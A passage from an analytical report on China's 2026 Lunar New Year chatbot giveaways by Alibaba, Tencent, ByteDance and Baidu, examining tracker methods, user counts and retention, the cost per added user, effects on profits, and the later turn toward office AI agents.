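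The other way is to work from app store data. Stores publish an app's rank and ratings, which do not directly show how many people use it. Apptopia's *How do you calculate your downloads and revenue estimates?* describes the American firm's method. More than 225,000 apps share their real numbers with Apptopia, which uses them to build models and collects rankings, ratings and prices from the stores every hour. If the firm knows how many downloads one app needed to rank tenth, it can estimate the downloads of another app that ranks tenth.

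However, downloads are a poor guide to daily use because they miss returning users, such as someone who installed Doubao in 2024 and opened it again during the Gala. A tracker that relies on store data needs another way to count these users, and errors in that count would affect Doubao more than a new app such as Qwen. This may be why AICPB's early February figure for Doubao is so low, though AICPB has not published its full method for counting daily users.

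QuestMobile says little about how it gathers its data either. The public description of its databases covers what they measure, and shows that QuestMobile tracks standalone apps separately from "mini programs", the small apps that run inside WeChat, Alipay and Baidu. According to QuestMobile's *Company Profile*, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu all use its data. They would presumably notice if its estimates for their own apps were wildly wrong, but they are its customers, so this is not quite an independent check.

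Both methods work best when people behave as they usually do. AppTweak, which also estimates downloads, advises using such numbers to compare apps and follow trends, not as exact figures, and warns that they become less accurate when an app's performance changes suddenly. A giveaway that multiplies an app's daily users tenfold in two days is a very sudden change. Trackers' methods are not precise enough to justify a figure to the nearest million, such as AICPB's 203 million.

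Trackers also differ in which uses they count. For its April data, iResearch's *2026年4月中国头部AI用户行为月报* (2026) combined apps, websites and individuals' direct connections to the models, while AICPB left websites out. This made little difference for the Chinese giveaways, because the new users came through phones. Visits to the Qwen, Doubao and Yuanbao websites fell by 9% to 22% in February, according to ToolsWithAI, probably because people were away from their desks.

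Leaving out website visits matters more for Qwen's third place in the world. Qwen is fairly close behind ChatGPT on mobile, where Synaptic's *Market overviews* (2026) estimates that ChatGPT had 297 million users in February. The gap is much larger on the web. *Market overviews* counts 5.72 billion visits to ChatGPT's website that month, about 180 times ToolsWithAI's figure for Qwen's website.

### Baidu's 200 million users

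Ernie's roughly 202 million monthly users would put it level with Qwen in February, but Baidu defines these as search users who clicked Ernie's button. Baidu could reach that total if fewer than three in ten of its monthly search users clicked the button once.

Few people used Ernie through its separate app. QuestMobile estimated that the app peaked at 826,000 daily users and 3.4 million weekly users. Even if it had drawn 3.4 million entirely different people in each of four weeks, it would have had only 13.6 million users in the month, about a fifteenth of Baidu's figure.

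Both counts are valid, since someone who asks Ernie a question in the search app is using a chatbot. But if Tencent counted Yuanbao users the same way, it could include everyone who tapped a Yuanbao button in WeChat that month.

Relabeling an app can have a similar effect. In March 2025, Quark, another Alibaba product, was AICPB's most popular Chinese AI app, ahead of Doubao, and had nearly 150 million monthly users. Jiang reports that Quark had been a cloud storage and search service until Alibaba turned it into an AI assistant. Many of those users had presumably come for the storage.

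Baidu's figure of 200 million doesn't show whether its giveaway worked, because Ernie had already reached that number before the holiday. Weekly use of the separate app rose in mid-February to 55% above its average for the year, but that was only about 1.2 million more people. Daily and weekly use of the main search app fell week by week from the start of the year despite the red envelopes. The campaign may still have persuaded more searchers to press the Ernie button, but neither of QuestMobile's counts would show that.

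### Who came first and second?

Doubao had the most daily users at the holiday peak, according to the trackers QuestMobile and AICPB. Both recorded large increases for Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao. Even by AICPB's lower estimates, Qwen's daily use at least tripled.

Second place depends on whose numbers are used. QuestMobile counted 73.5 million users on Qwen's best day and 40.5 million on Yuanbao's. AICPB's figures were 30 million for Qwen and 50 million for Yuanbao, which led Pan and Goh to report that Qwen had the lowest peak of the three despite Alibaba's 3 billion yuan giveaway.

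Qwen probably reached more people than Yuanbao in February, even if Yuanbao was busier on New Year's Eve. AICPB's own monthly count for Qwen, 203 million, is well above the 114 million that Tencent claimed for Yuanbao in mid-February, and QuestMobile had Qwen at 165 million in its best week against 56 million for Yuanbao. AppInChina's ranking is the exception, but it is hard to reconcile with the weekly data.

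Adding up the three apps' gains would not give the number of people who took up AI that month. All three companies would count a student who ordered a free tea from Qwen, entered Yuanbao's cash draw at midnight and made a portrait with Doubao during the Gala. No published figures show how many people used all three apps, or how many had never used a chatbot before.

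## Whether the new users stayed

In early summer, Qwen had about as many monthly users as in March and several times as many as before the giveaway. Doubao kept growing, while Yuanbao lost almost all of its holiday gain in daily users soon after the cash giveaway ended. These figures cover all users. Neither the companies nor the trackers appear to have published the share of people who came for a free tea or a red envelope and were still using the app months later.

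### Morgan Stanley's three rankings

Morgan Stanley reviewed the campaigns in early March, using QuestMobile's data. According to Wallstreetcn, the bank ranked the three largest apps differently on each of its three measures.

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Doubao | Qwen | Yuanbao |
| Engagement | Doubao | Yuanbao | Qwen |
| Retention | Qwen | Doubao | Yuanbao |

The bank measured engagement by the average user's daily minutes in the app, and retention by how well daily use held up after Lunar New Year's Eve. Daily use of Yuanbao fell nearly to its old level. Doubao's dropped noticeably but settled above where it had started, and Qwen's stayed well above its earlier level.

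Oddly, people seemed to keep using Qwen even as they spent less time in it. Average time in the app fell from 6.3 minutes a day before the campaign to 3 minutes in the week of 16 to 22 February. On Doubao it fell from 10.2 minutes to 8.7. Yuanbao averaged about 6.5 minutes over three weeks in February, roughly 32% less than in January.

### Why the average time fell

Average time per user can fall even if no one uses the app less. Suppose an app has 100 daily users who each spend 6 minutes in it, for a total of 600 minutes. A giveaway then brings in 300 people who each spend 2 minutes ordering a drink. The total doubles to 1,200 minutes, but the app now has 400 users, so the average halves to 3 minutes.

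Something similar probably happened to Qwen. *Monthly App Tracker* (Shi and Guo, 2026), a report from the Japanese bank Nomura, gives QuestMobile's figures for average daily users over the whole of January and February. Multiplying these by the minutes per user roughly estimates the total time people spent in each app.

| App | Daily users, January | Daily users, February | Total minutes a day, before | Total minutes a day, February |
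|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 5.7 million | 38 million | 36 million | 114 million |
| Doubao | 74.5 million | 95.8 million | 760 million | 833 million |
| Yuanbao | 7 million | 17.2 million | 67 million | 112 million |

The totals are approximate because the February minutes for Qwen and Doubao come from a single week, and Yuanbao's January average of about 9.6 minutes is calculated from the 32% fall. But total time rose for all three apps, and it roughly tripled for Qwen even using the lowest weekly average.

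If Qwen's existing users still spent 6.3 minutes a day on it, newcomers averaging about 2.4 minutes, long enough to order a tea, would have brought the overall average down to 3. Existing users may also have cut back, but the lower average is not evidence that they did.

Qwen's average also rose, to 7 minutes in the week of 2 to 8 February, when the giveaway opened and the app kept failing, then fell to 5 minutes the following week. Some of the extra time in the first week may have come from people repeatedly trying to place an order.

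Morgan Stanley took the low figure as a sign that people were coming to Qwen to use coupons. That seems right, but minutes are a poor way to compare a shopping assistant with a chatbot that people talk to or make pictures with. If Alibaba made ordering faster, people would spend less time in Qwen, and its engagement would look worse.

### Why early March was too soon

Wallstreetcn published Morgan Stanley's findings on 3 March, the last day of Qwen's extended coupons, so many Qwen users still had coupons to spend throughout the period the data covered. Tencent's draw and ByteDance's Gala promotion had already ended. Morgan Stanley cautioned that the extensions might explain part of Qwen's lead.

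The bank's starting date, 16 February, also made Qwen's decline look smaller, because much of it had already happened. Doubao and Yuanbao both peaked that day, so the comparison captures their whole decline. By QuestMobile's count, Qwen had peaked nine days earlier. Its weekly users fell by 23%, from 165 million to 127 million, between the week before New Year's Eve and the week beginning that day.

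Other trackers found the same pattern. AICPB's data, reported by Reuters, show that Yuanbao had the sharpest fall and Qwen the smallest. Qwen still had 22 million daily users on 21 February, 73% of the peak AICPB recorded five days earlier. AICPB attributed this to Qwen's focus on "practical, everyday use cases". But those purchases were still discounted, so these figures have the same flaw.

Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance comes out on top in China's Lunar New Year battle* (2026) reports that MoonFox, another Chinese data company, also found that Qwen declined relatively little and that Yuanbao's surge was short-lived. Since three trackers agree, the early ranking was probably accurate for February. Their agreement does not help explain why Qwen declined so little, because all three covered users who had coupons.

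Chinascope's *Massive Lunar New Year Promotions Boost Chinese AI Apps* (2026) relays a much more pessimistic estimate from the Epoch Times that only 12% to 13% of users would remain after 30 days. The newspaper published this on 28 February, 22 days after Qwen's giveaway opened and 12 days after the Gala. That was too early to measure 30-day retention for either, so the figure must be at least partly a forecast.

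A retention rate would also need a definition. App companies often count someone as retained after 30 days only if they open the app on the thirtieth day itself. Someone who orders lunch through Qwen every Saturday would usually not count as retained by this definition, but would count as an active user every month. An app with a 13% rate on that single day could therefore have a much higher rate over a month.

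### After the coupons expired

QuestMobile's later counts, first for the first quarter of 2026 and then from its half-year ranking, are a better test of whether the new users stayed. 凤凰网科技's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026) reports the half-year ranking.

| App | Monthly users, first quarter | Monthly users, half-year ranking | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 345 million | 382 million | +37 million |
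| Qwen | 166 million | 167 million | +1 million |
| DeepSeek | 127 million | 130 million | +3 million |

The first-quarter figure of 166 million users for Qwen is probably the count for March alone. If it were an average that included the app's weak January, Qwen would have had far more than 166 million users in February and March, and the later figure of 167 million would be a steep fall. Zhu (2026) reports in *China's AI app market*, an analysis from the consultancy Sinolytics, that Doubao had roughly twice as many users as the next app in March, which matches 345 million for Doubao and 166 million for Qwen.

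TechNode (2026) dates the half-year figures to May, along with a total of 499 million users for all standalone AI apps. 杨 (2026), in *QuestMobile2026 中国移动互联网半年报告*, gives the same total for June, which is the more natural month for a half-year report. Qwen's second batch of coupons expired on 30 April, before either of those months but after March, so some people in the March count may still have been using up their credit.

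Qwen therefore kept its monthly total after the last holiday discount ended, a better result than Morgan Stanley's warning suggested. If only 13% of the 150 to 200 million people Qwen gained in February had used it again in March, it would have kept 20 to 26 million of them. Adding the roughly 31 million January users inferred from AICPB's data gives fewer than 60 million, about a third of QuestMobile's count.

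However, some people had probably left before March. QuestMobile counted 165 million users in Qwen's best week, and February's total must have been higher unless nobody else used it in the other three weeks. March's total of 166 million would then be a drop. Qwen's monthly total seems to have fallen once, soon after the holiday, and then levelled off.

Another tracker, Analysys, put Doubao at 338 million monthly users in July and Qwen second at 145 million (김현민 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] 中 AI 앱 시장, 월간 사용자 5.77억명…동반·교육형 AI가 뜬다*). Both figures are 12% to 13% below QuestMobile's half-year counts. The gap is about the same for both apps, so it probably comes from a difference in method rather than a sudden loss of Qwen users in July.

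Yuanbao was not in QuestMobile's top three, so it had fewer than 130 million monthly users by the middle of the year. It could have grown or shrunk since February, when Tencent claimed 114 million. The best evidence that it lost its holiday visitors is still the fall in daily use that Morgan Stanley and AICPB both found.

The newest count for Doubao is 419 million users in September, from 观点网's *QuestMobile报告称AI应用入口大战接近尾声 豆包DeepSeek月人均使用超65次* (2026). This total excludes duplicates and may cover more than the standalone app. Even so, Doubao kept growing long after the Gala giveaway ended.

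### A steady total can hide people leaving

None of these counts measures retention, because a monthly total can stay the same even if the users change. If an app had 100 users in March and 100 in June, but only 40 people used it in both months, it would have lost 60% of its March users with no change in its total.

A large app can lose users quickly without the loss showing in its total. If a fifth of Qwen's 166 million users stopped using it each month, Alibaba would need to bring in 33 million new or returning users a month to keep the total level. It had the means, since it was still advertising Qwen and could send shoppers there from its other apps.

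To measure retention, Alibaba would have to check, for example, how many of the people who first opened Qwen between 6 and 17 February opened it again in June. Knowing how many of them bought something at full price would be even more useful.

Li Hao, the delivery driver, went back to Doubao after getting one free tea through Qwen. "After that, I didn't use it again," Li told NPR, in a report republished by Michigan Public. If that remained true, Li counted as a monthly Qwen user in February but not in March. Li counted as a Doubao user in both months, so Qwen's giveaway didn't add Li to the total number of people using AI apps. Li's case doesn't show how many others did the same.

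The combined number of monthly users of AI apps held up after the holiday. Analysys found that it rose by 22.1% in February, the biggest monthly rise in a year. After that, it first fell in June, by 0.4%, and grew again by 1.8% in July. *QuestMobile 2026全景生态流量秋季报告* (杨, 2026) put the total at 537 million by August. People who gave up on one chatbot after the holiday either moved to another, as Li did, or were replaced by at least as many new users.

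### DeepSeek, which had no big giveaway

DeepSeek did not announce a holiday giveaway, and Zhu describes its part in large promotions as limited. Its monthly users barely grew between January and March, while Qwen's grew faster than any other app's. If all Chinese chatbots had been growing quickly in early 2026 for some other reason, such as growing curiosity about AI, DeepSeek should have grown quickly too. This makes Qwen's jump hard to explain without the giveaway.

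The comparison is less favorable to Alibaba after March. Between then and the middle of the year, Alibaba's Qwen added 1 million users after giving away billions of yuan in tea, while DeepSeek added 3 million without such a giveaway. DeepSeek had lost users the previous autumn, when QuestMobile counted 145 million, but it kept its audience during the giveaways even though three much richer companies were paying people to use other apps.

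The two apps also differed in ways unrelated to coupons. Alibaba released a new model, Qwen 3.5, during the holiday, while DeepSeek's rumoured V4 did not appear, according to Nikkei Asia. Alibaba had only just added food ordering to Qwen, and it kept adding shopping features through the spring. The new model and features may have kept some users who came for the tea and attracted others. John Choi, an analyst at the brokerage Daiwa, thought that model quality and connected services would both matter for keeping users.

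Doubao's growth may likewise be partly due to ByteDance's new models. Diandian Data's *Seedance 2.0 boosted the rapid growth of tofu buns after the festival* (2026) attributes Doubao's continued growth to the company's video generator. ("Tofu buns" is a mistranslation of Doubao, which means "bean bun".) ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 four days before the Gala, so its effect is difficult to separate from the Gala's.

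The video model may not have attracted many new users. ByteDance also put Seedance 2.0 into Jimeng, its video-making app, and Jimeng's monthly users rose by only 3% in February, according to Shi and Guo. Its revenue was 270% higher than a year earlier, so the model seems to have increased spending by keen users more than it attracted new ones. But many people use Jimeng on a computer, which the app figures don't count, and someone who wanted to try one funny video might well have used Doubao instead. In any case, a model released in February is unlikely to be the main reason Doubao was still adding tens of millions of users in the summer.

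### How often people came back

In its autumn report, published on 3 November, QuestMobile said the contest to become people's main AI app was nearly over and the companies had moved from collecting users to getting them to come back often. Qwen looks much weaker by that standard, based on the figures in 每日经济新闻's *AI入口大战接近尾声* (2026).

| App | Uses per monthly user, September | Minutes per monthly user, September |
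|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 72.0 | 132.5 |
| DeepSeek | 65.9 | 136.7 |
| Yuanbao | 38.7 | Well below the top two |
| Kimi (from the startup Moonshot) | 26.2 | Well below the top two |
| Qwen | Under 20 | Well below the top two |

The average Doubao user opened the app 72 times in September, or more than twice a day, while the average Qwen user opened it fewer than 20 times. If Qwen still had about 167 million monthly users, they opened it at most 3.3 billion times that month, compared with about 30 billion times for Doubao's 419 million users. Doubao would then have had about two and a half times as many users as Qwen but at least nine times as much use.

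Alibaba wanted Qwen to be the app people turn to first, but fewer than 20 visits a month suggests that most users did not treat it that way. A low figure is partly to be expected, because people associate the app with shopping and most of them have more questions in a month than things to buy.

Between June and September, Doubao's average uses per user fell by 6.1% and its average minutes per user by 7.8%, while DeepSeek's rose by 5.8% and 9.5%. This could be a smaller version of the February effect. If the counts of 382 million and 419 million measure the same thing, Doubao had almost 10% more users in September, and its total uses rose by about 3% despite the lower average.

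Yuanbao's 38.7 uses are more surprising because Morgan Stanley had ranked it last for retention. The people who remained after the red envelopes ran out opened it about twice as often as Qwen's users opened Qwen. If Yuanbao still had 86 million monthly users in September, three-quarters of the number Tencent claimed in February, its total opens were at least equal to Qwen's.

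## What the companies got for their money

Alibaba spent about 29 yuan on coupons for each monthly user that Qwen gained in February. Alibaba could earn that back from someone who regularly shops through the app, but a person who only asks free questions costs it a little more with every answer. In November 2026, Alibaba and Tencent were both still reporting multibillion-yuan quarterly losses on their AI products. The assistants that had begun to bring in substantial revenue were for office work and had not been part of the giveaways.

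### The bet on an "everything app"

Kyle Chan, who follows Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, says Alibaba wants Qwen to be the new everything app, according to Michigan Public. People would start there for anything they wanted to do online and for some of what they do offline.

The owner of such an app could take a commission on each purchase. It could also sell advertising, since a chatbot shows only a few shops when someone asks for a milk tea, and shops would presumably pay to be among them. It would also learn what people want from requests written in their own words. Alibaba describes a "flywheel" in which AI brings new business to its shopping sites and feedback from users improves its models.

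KrASIA says Qwen could plausibly make money from commissions, but doubts that one holiday campaign could change people's habits enough. Shoppers often want to compare products, buy several things together or come back to a decision later, and these are awkward to do in a chat. After weak sales inside ChatGPT, Walmart began putting its own chatbot, Sparky, into ChatGPT and Google's Gemini.

Alibaba has an advantage over OpenAI here because it owns both the chatbot and the shopping sites. But this also means that many orders placed through Qwen may have just moved from another Alibaba app. Alibaba gains a sale only if the customer would otherwise have used a rival such as Meituan, or bought nothing.

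Kenneth Fong, head of Chinese internet research at the bank UBS, sees a similar limit for the whole industry. He said in September that the time people spend on their phones is hardly growing (Lucia, 2026, *Better Models Aren't Enough*). Time spent in a chatbot therefore has to come largely from other apps, some of which belong to the company that makes the chatbot.

So far, Alibaba's results show no obvious boost to its shopping business. Its revenue from merchants, largely for advertising and commissions, grew by 8% in January to March after adjusting for an accounting change, then by 1% in each of the next two quarters. Alibaba blamed weaker sales for the first slowdown, and growth might have been even lower without Qwen. Raising this revenue by 1.5% for a year would bring in about 5 billion yuan, as much as the coupons cost, but such a small effect would be hard to spot.

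### What each new user cost

Qwen's coupons cost about 29 yuan ($4) per added monthly user, based on Morgan Stanley's estimate of 5 billion yuan for the coupons and a rise of about 172 million in AICPB's monthly user count. That increase includes people who ordered one free tea and then stopped using the app.

A fairer calculation counts only the users who remained after the coupons expired. QuestMobile put Qwen at 167 million monthly users in May or June, but its figure for the start of the year is a weekly average of 17 million. The monthly total then must have been between 17 million, if the same people used the app every week, and about 75 million, if completely different people did. Qwen had therefore gained between 92 and 150 million monthly users by the middle of the year, at 33 to 54 yuan each. The true cost is probably near the lower end, because many people use the same app from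 week to week.

Daily users cost more to gain. The table shows Morgan Stanley's spending figures divided by the growth in each app's average daily users from January to February, as measured by QuestMobile.

| App | Spending | Added daily users | Cost per added daily user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 5 billion yuan | 32.3 million | 155 yuan |
| Yuanbao | 1 billion yuan | 10.2 million | 98 yuan |
| Doubao | 1.5 billion yuan | 21.3 million | 70 yuan |

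Doubao's giveaway cost more than 1.5 billion yuan, since that figure covers only its technology prizes. Tencent spent less per added user on Yuanbao than Alibaba did on Qwen, but Yuanbao lost nearly all of its gain within days, so Tencent may have got less for its money.

All these figures are accurate only if every new user came because of the giveaway. If only half came because of the coupons, each of those users cost twice as much.

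People appear to have kept trying Qwen's shopping features after the holiday. Alibaba said in August that 250 million people had bought something through the app's AI for the first time, up from about 140 million at the end of February. Some of the roughly 110 million additional buyers had coupons that were valid until 30 April, and the figure doesn't measure how many people made a second purchase.

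### How much a user would have to spend

If Alibaba earned a 3% commission on purchases through Qwen, each remaining user would have to spend 1,100 to 1,800 yuan for it to recover 33 to 54 yuan per user. That is 44 to 72 teas at 25 yuan each, or two or three flights at the average fare of just over 700 yuan. Only purchases that Alibaba would not otherwise have got should count toward this spending.

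Qwen also costs money to run. In April to June, Alibaba's AI division lost 13.9 billion yuan, 10.6 billion more than a year earlier. Alibaba attributed the larger loss to investment in AI and to the higher cost of the computing Qwen needs to answer users. If the whole increase came from running Qwen, each of its 167 million monthly users would have cost about 21 yuan a month. The real cost must be well below that, since developing new models is expensive.

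An estimate based on use is much lower. A person who opens the app 20 times a month and uses 5,000 tokens each time would use 100,000 tokens a month. At 16 yuan per million tokens, ByteDance's top price for developers, this would cost 1.6 yuan. Pictures and complicated shopping requests would cost more.

| Running cost per user | Coupons plus a year of running costs | Purchases needed at 3% commission |
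|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33–54 yuan | 1,100–1,800 yuan |
| 1.6 yuan a month | 52–73 yuan | 1,700–2,400 yuan |
| 5 yuan a month | 93–114 yuan | 3,100–3,800 yuan |

At 5 yuan a month, a year of free answers costs more than the coupons did, and Alibaba has to pay for them again the next year. The heaviest users cost the most. A student who asks ten homework questions a day and never buys anything adds to an app's daily usage but brings in no money unless the app has advertising or a subscription.

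These amounts are possible. Many people in China spend several thousand yuan a year online, and computing is getting cheaper. But Qwen's holiday customers placed only about 1.5 orders each, mostly for cheap things, so they would have to change their habits a lot.

### Is a chatbot like a payment app?

The analyst George Chen compared the giveaways to the contest between WeChat Pay and Alipay a decade earlier. WeChat Pay kept many of its users because their bank cards stayed linked and their relatives sent red envelopes through it.

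Someone who took Qwen's free tea could go back to Doubao without moving any money or persuading friends to switch too. People can also use several chatbots at once, and they may notice little difference between them. In June, analysts at Bank of America Securities described "limited capability gaps" between Chinese AI models (Jiang, 2026, *AI for less*). They were discussing competition in general, but if the models are similar, users lose little by switching.

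Yicai Global's *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China’s Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI* (2026) points out that serving one more user cost older internet companies almost nothing, so they could buy an audience and earn the money back from advertising. A chatbot, however, uses a lot of computing for every request. It also lacks a network effect like that of WeChat Pay, which became more useful each time a friend or a shop joined. A new Qwen user makes the app noticeably more useful to others only to the extent that Alibaba learns from that user's requests.

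A chatbot connected to other services can become hard to leave. Qwen already has Alipay users' addresses and payment details. It might also remember that a customer wants tea without ice, or has a daughter who is allergic to peanuts. A customer who switched to another chatbot would have to explain all this again.

The payment details and addresses that Qwen uses belong to Alipay and Alibaba's shopping services, which people can keep using if they delete Qwen. These details give Qwen an advantage over DeepSeek, which has no payment service of its own, but a smaller one over Yuanbao, which connects to WeChat Pay. Stored preferences could give people a stronger reason to stay, but a chatbot has to learn them. In September, the average Doubao user opened the app more than three and a half times as often as the average Qwen user, so Doubao had more chances to learn each user's preferences.

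In May, Alibaba also launched a Qwen shopping assistant inside Taobao, making it easier to use its AI without opening the Qwen app. The company reported rapid growth in the assistant's use. That may help Alibaba's sales, but it weakens the idea that people will start their shopping in a separate chatbot.

Chen told NPR that competition between Alibaba and Tencent had helped China's e-commerce grow quickly. The giveaways may have had a similar effect on AI, since the total number of people using AI apps rose in February and stayed up. But the comparison works less well for any one company, which can pay to introduce someone to chatbots and then lose that person to a rival.

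### The effect on profits

Alibaba had an operating loss of 848 million yuan in January to March 2026, compared with a profit of 28.5 billion a year earlier. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that it was the company's first operating loss since 2021. If Alibaba paid for all 5 billion yuan of Qwen's coupons, they turned what would have been an operating profit of about 4 billion into a loss, but they explain only about a sixth of the fall from the previous year.

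The rest came mainly from other spending, including on food delivery and AI. Alibaba had 17.3 billion yuan more cash going out than coming in, and it named the cost of winning Qwen users as one reason. It did not say how much of this cost came from the New Year campaign. The outflow did no immediate harm to Alibaba's finances, since it still had 520.8 billion yuan in cash and other liquid investments at the end of March.

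Tencent's giveaway is much harder to find in its accounts. Its first-quarter marketing expenses were 11.3 billion yuan, higher than a year earlier but below the previous quarter's 13 billion, according to Tencent's *Significant Progress in Hy Capabilities and Productivity AI Agents* (2026). A billion yuan in red envelopes is less than the company spends on marketing every two weeks.

The continuing cost of AI is far larger than the cost of the giveaways. Tencent reports its operating profit with and without its new AI products, and the difference has grown since the giveaway.

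| 2026 | Loss of Alibaba's AI division | Reduction in Tencent's operating profit from new AI products |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | Not reported separately | 8.8 billion yuan |
| April–June | 13.9 billion yuan | About 10 billion yuan |
| July–September | 10.5 billion yuan | 15.2 billion yuan |

The two columns measure slightly different things. The list of products in Tencent's figures changes slightly from quarter to quarter, and Alibaba's division includes its AI laboratories. But neither company's costs disappeared when the coupons and red envelopes ended. In its third-quarter results, Tencent attributes its higher administrative costs mainly to research and development, including work on its Hy models and on AI for WeChat. Yicai Global uses the first-quarter gap to illustrate the cost of the push for consumers, though only part of that money went on Yuanbao.

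Tencent makes money from AI mostly by improving businesses it already had. Its advertising revenue rose by 20% in the first quarter, partly because AI helped choose which advertisements people saw. Tencent did not need to give Yuanbao users red envelopes to get that benefit. Before those results, Bloomberg Intelligence analysts expected no significant outside revenue from AI in 2026 but continued benefits for advertising, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Chinese tech giant Tencent sees Q1 profit jump after AI bets* (2026).

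### Trying to charge users

According to Zhu, ByteDance was reportedly preparing paid subscriptions for Doubao in May because of the cost of computing for so many users. Zhu also thinks the New Year promotions did much to build Doubao's audience, which would make the subscriptions an indirect result of the giveaways. But Doubao was already China's most popular chatbot before the promotions, so ByteDance would probably have faced the same computing costs a little later.

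Tencent was cautious about subscriptions. KrASIA, citing Reuters, reports that Tencent's managers had said the American model, in which users pay, was hard to copy in China. They expected revenue from businesses sooner than from consumers, according to Quartr's *Tencent (700) Q1 2026 earnings summary*.

Charging became harder in the early summer because prices for AI models were falling. ByteDance released a smaller version of its video model, Seedance 2.0, at half the price of the standard version. Tencent cut the price of one of its models by nearly 70%, and Alibaba offered its newest, Qwen3.7-Max, at half price for a shopping festival in June. Analysts told Jiang that costs were falling and that the models were becoming more alike. They did not mention the February giveaways. Unlike the offers of free tea, these discounts were mainly for people building or using AI tools.

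Alibaba's managers later said they had been restrained in promoting and subsidising AI apps and preferred to offer something distinctive, according to AlphaSense's *Alibaba Group Holding Ltd Earnings*, a summary of the company's call on its July to September results. That seems inconsistent with February but is more believable for the summer, when the AI division's loss narrowed and its revenue rose by 51% from a year earlier to 4.4 billion yuan, mainly because of demand for AI agents.

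### From free tea to office work

On 25 August, ByteDance launched Doubao Work, an assistant that can plan a task, use several programs and, with permission, operate a computer. Alibaba combined three of its workplace tools into a single Qwen product that month, and Tencent devoted more effort to WorkBuddy.

Yicai Global links this change directly to the February campaigns, saying they brought only short-lived traffic and retention far below expectations, so the companies turned to customers more willing to pay. This describes Yuanbao well, but Qwen still had about 167 million monthly users in early summer. The companies had also been working on office tools for some time, and in May Tencent was already calling WorkBuddy China's most widely used productivity agent. The disappointing giveaways may have sped up the change, but they probably did not cause it alone.

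The early sales were strong, as Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance Tout AI Office App Gains as User Numbers Surge* (2026) reports.

| | WorkBuddy (Tencent) | Doubao Work (ByteDance) |
|---|---|---|
| Daily users, November | Over 10 million | Over 8 million |
| Yearly revenue at the current rate | Over $500 million (about 3.3 billion yuan) | Over 2 billion yuan, from businesses |

Tencent calculated WorkBuddy's yearly revenue by assuming that sales would continue at the pace of the latest seven days. That revenue comes to about 330 yuan per daily user, more than twice what Alibaba paid in coupons for each daily user that Qwen added in February, but it is only roughly 0.4% of Tencent's total revenue.

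WorkBuddy may also be expensive to run. Its users consume more than 100 trillion tokens a day, or about 10 million each. Tencent therefore collects only about 0.09 yuan per million tokens, compared with ByteDance's top price of 16 yuan. An agent reads the same documents many times, which probably makes much of WorkBuddy's work cheap, so the low figure does not prove that Tencent loses money on it. But the amount by which AI products reduced Tencent's profit grew by about half in the quarter when WorkBuddy's revenue rose more than fivefold.

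Businesses may be demanding customers as well. Zhang Fa'en, chief scientist at the AI company AInnovation, told Yicai that Chinese companies are less used than American ones to paying for software subscriptions, and that they buy AI to cut costs, not to experiment. Xiong Wei, an analyst at UBS, also sees companies paying more attention to whether their AI bills are worth it, and thinks this will help cheaper Chinese models, at least for routine work.

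Yicai Global's November report says the companies found users through services they already had: Tencent through WeChat, and ByteDance and Alibaba through their workplace apps, Lark and DingTalk. It does not connect the office revenue with the New Year giveaways. The giveaways could have helped by making the names Doubao and Qwen more familiar, but WorkBuddy did well without sharing Yuanbao's name.

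On 30 November, after discounting its office service for Singles' Day, Alibaba began offering free memberships to it. The company was again using a giveaway to attract users, but this time to a product that companies might eventually buy.
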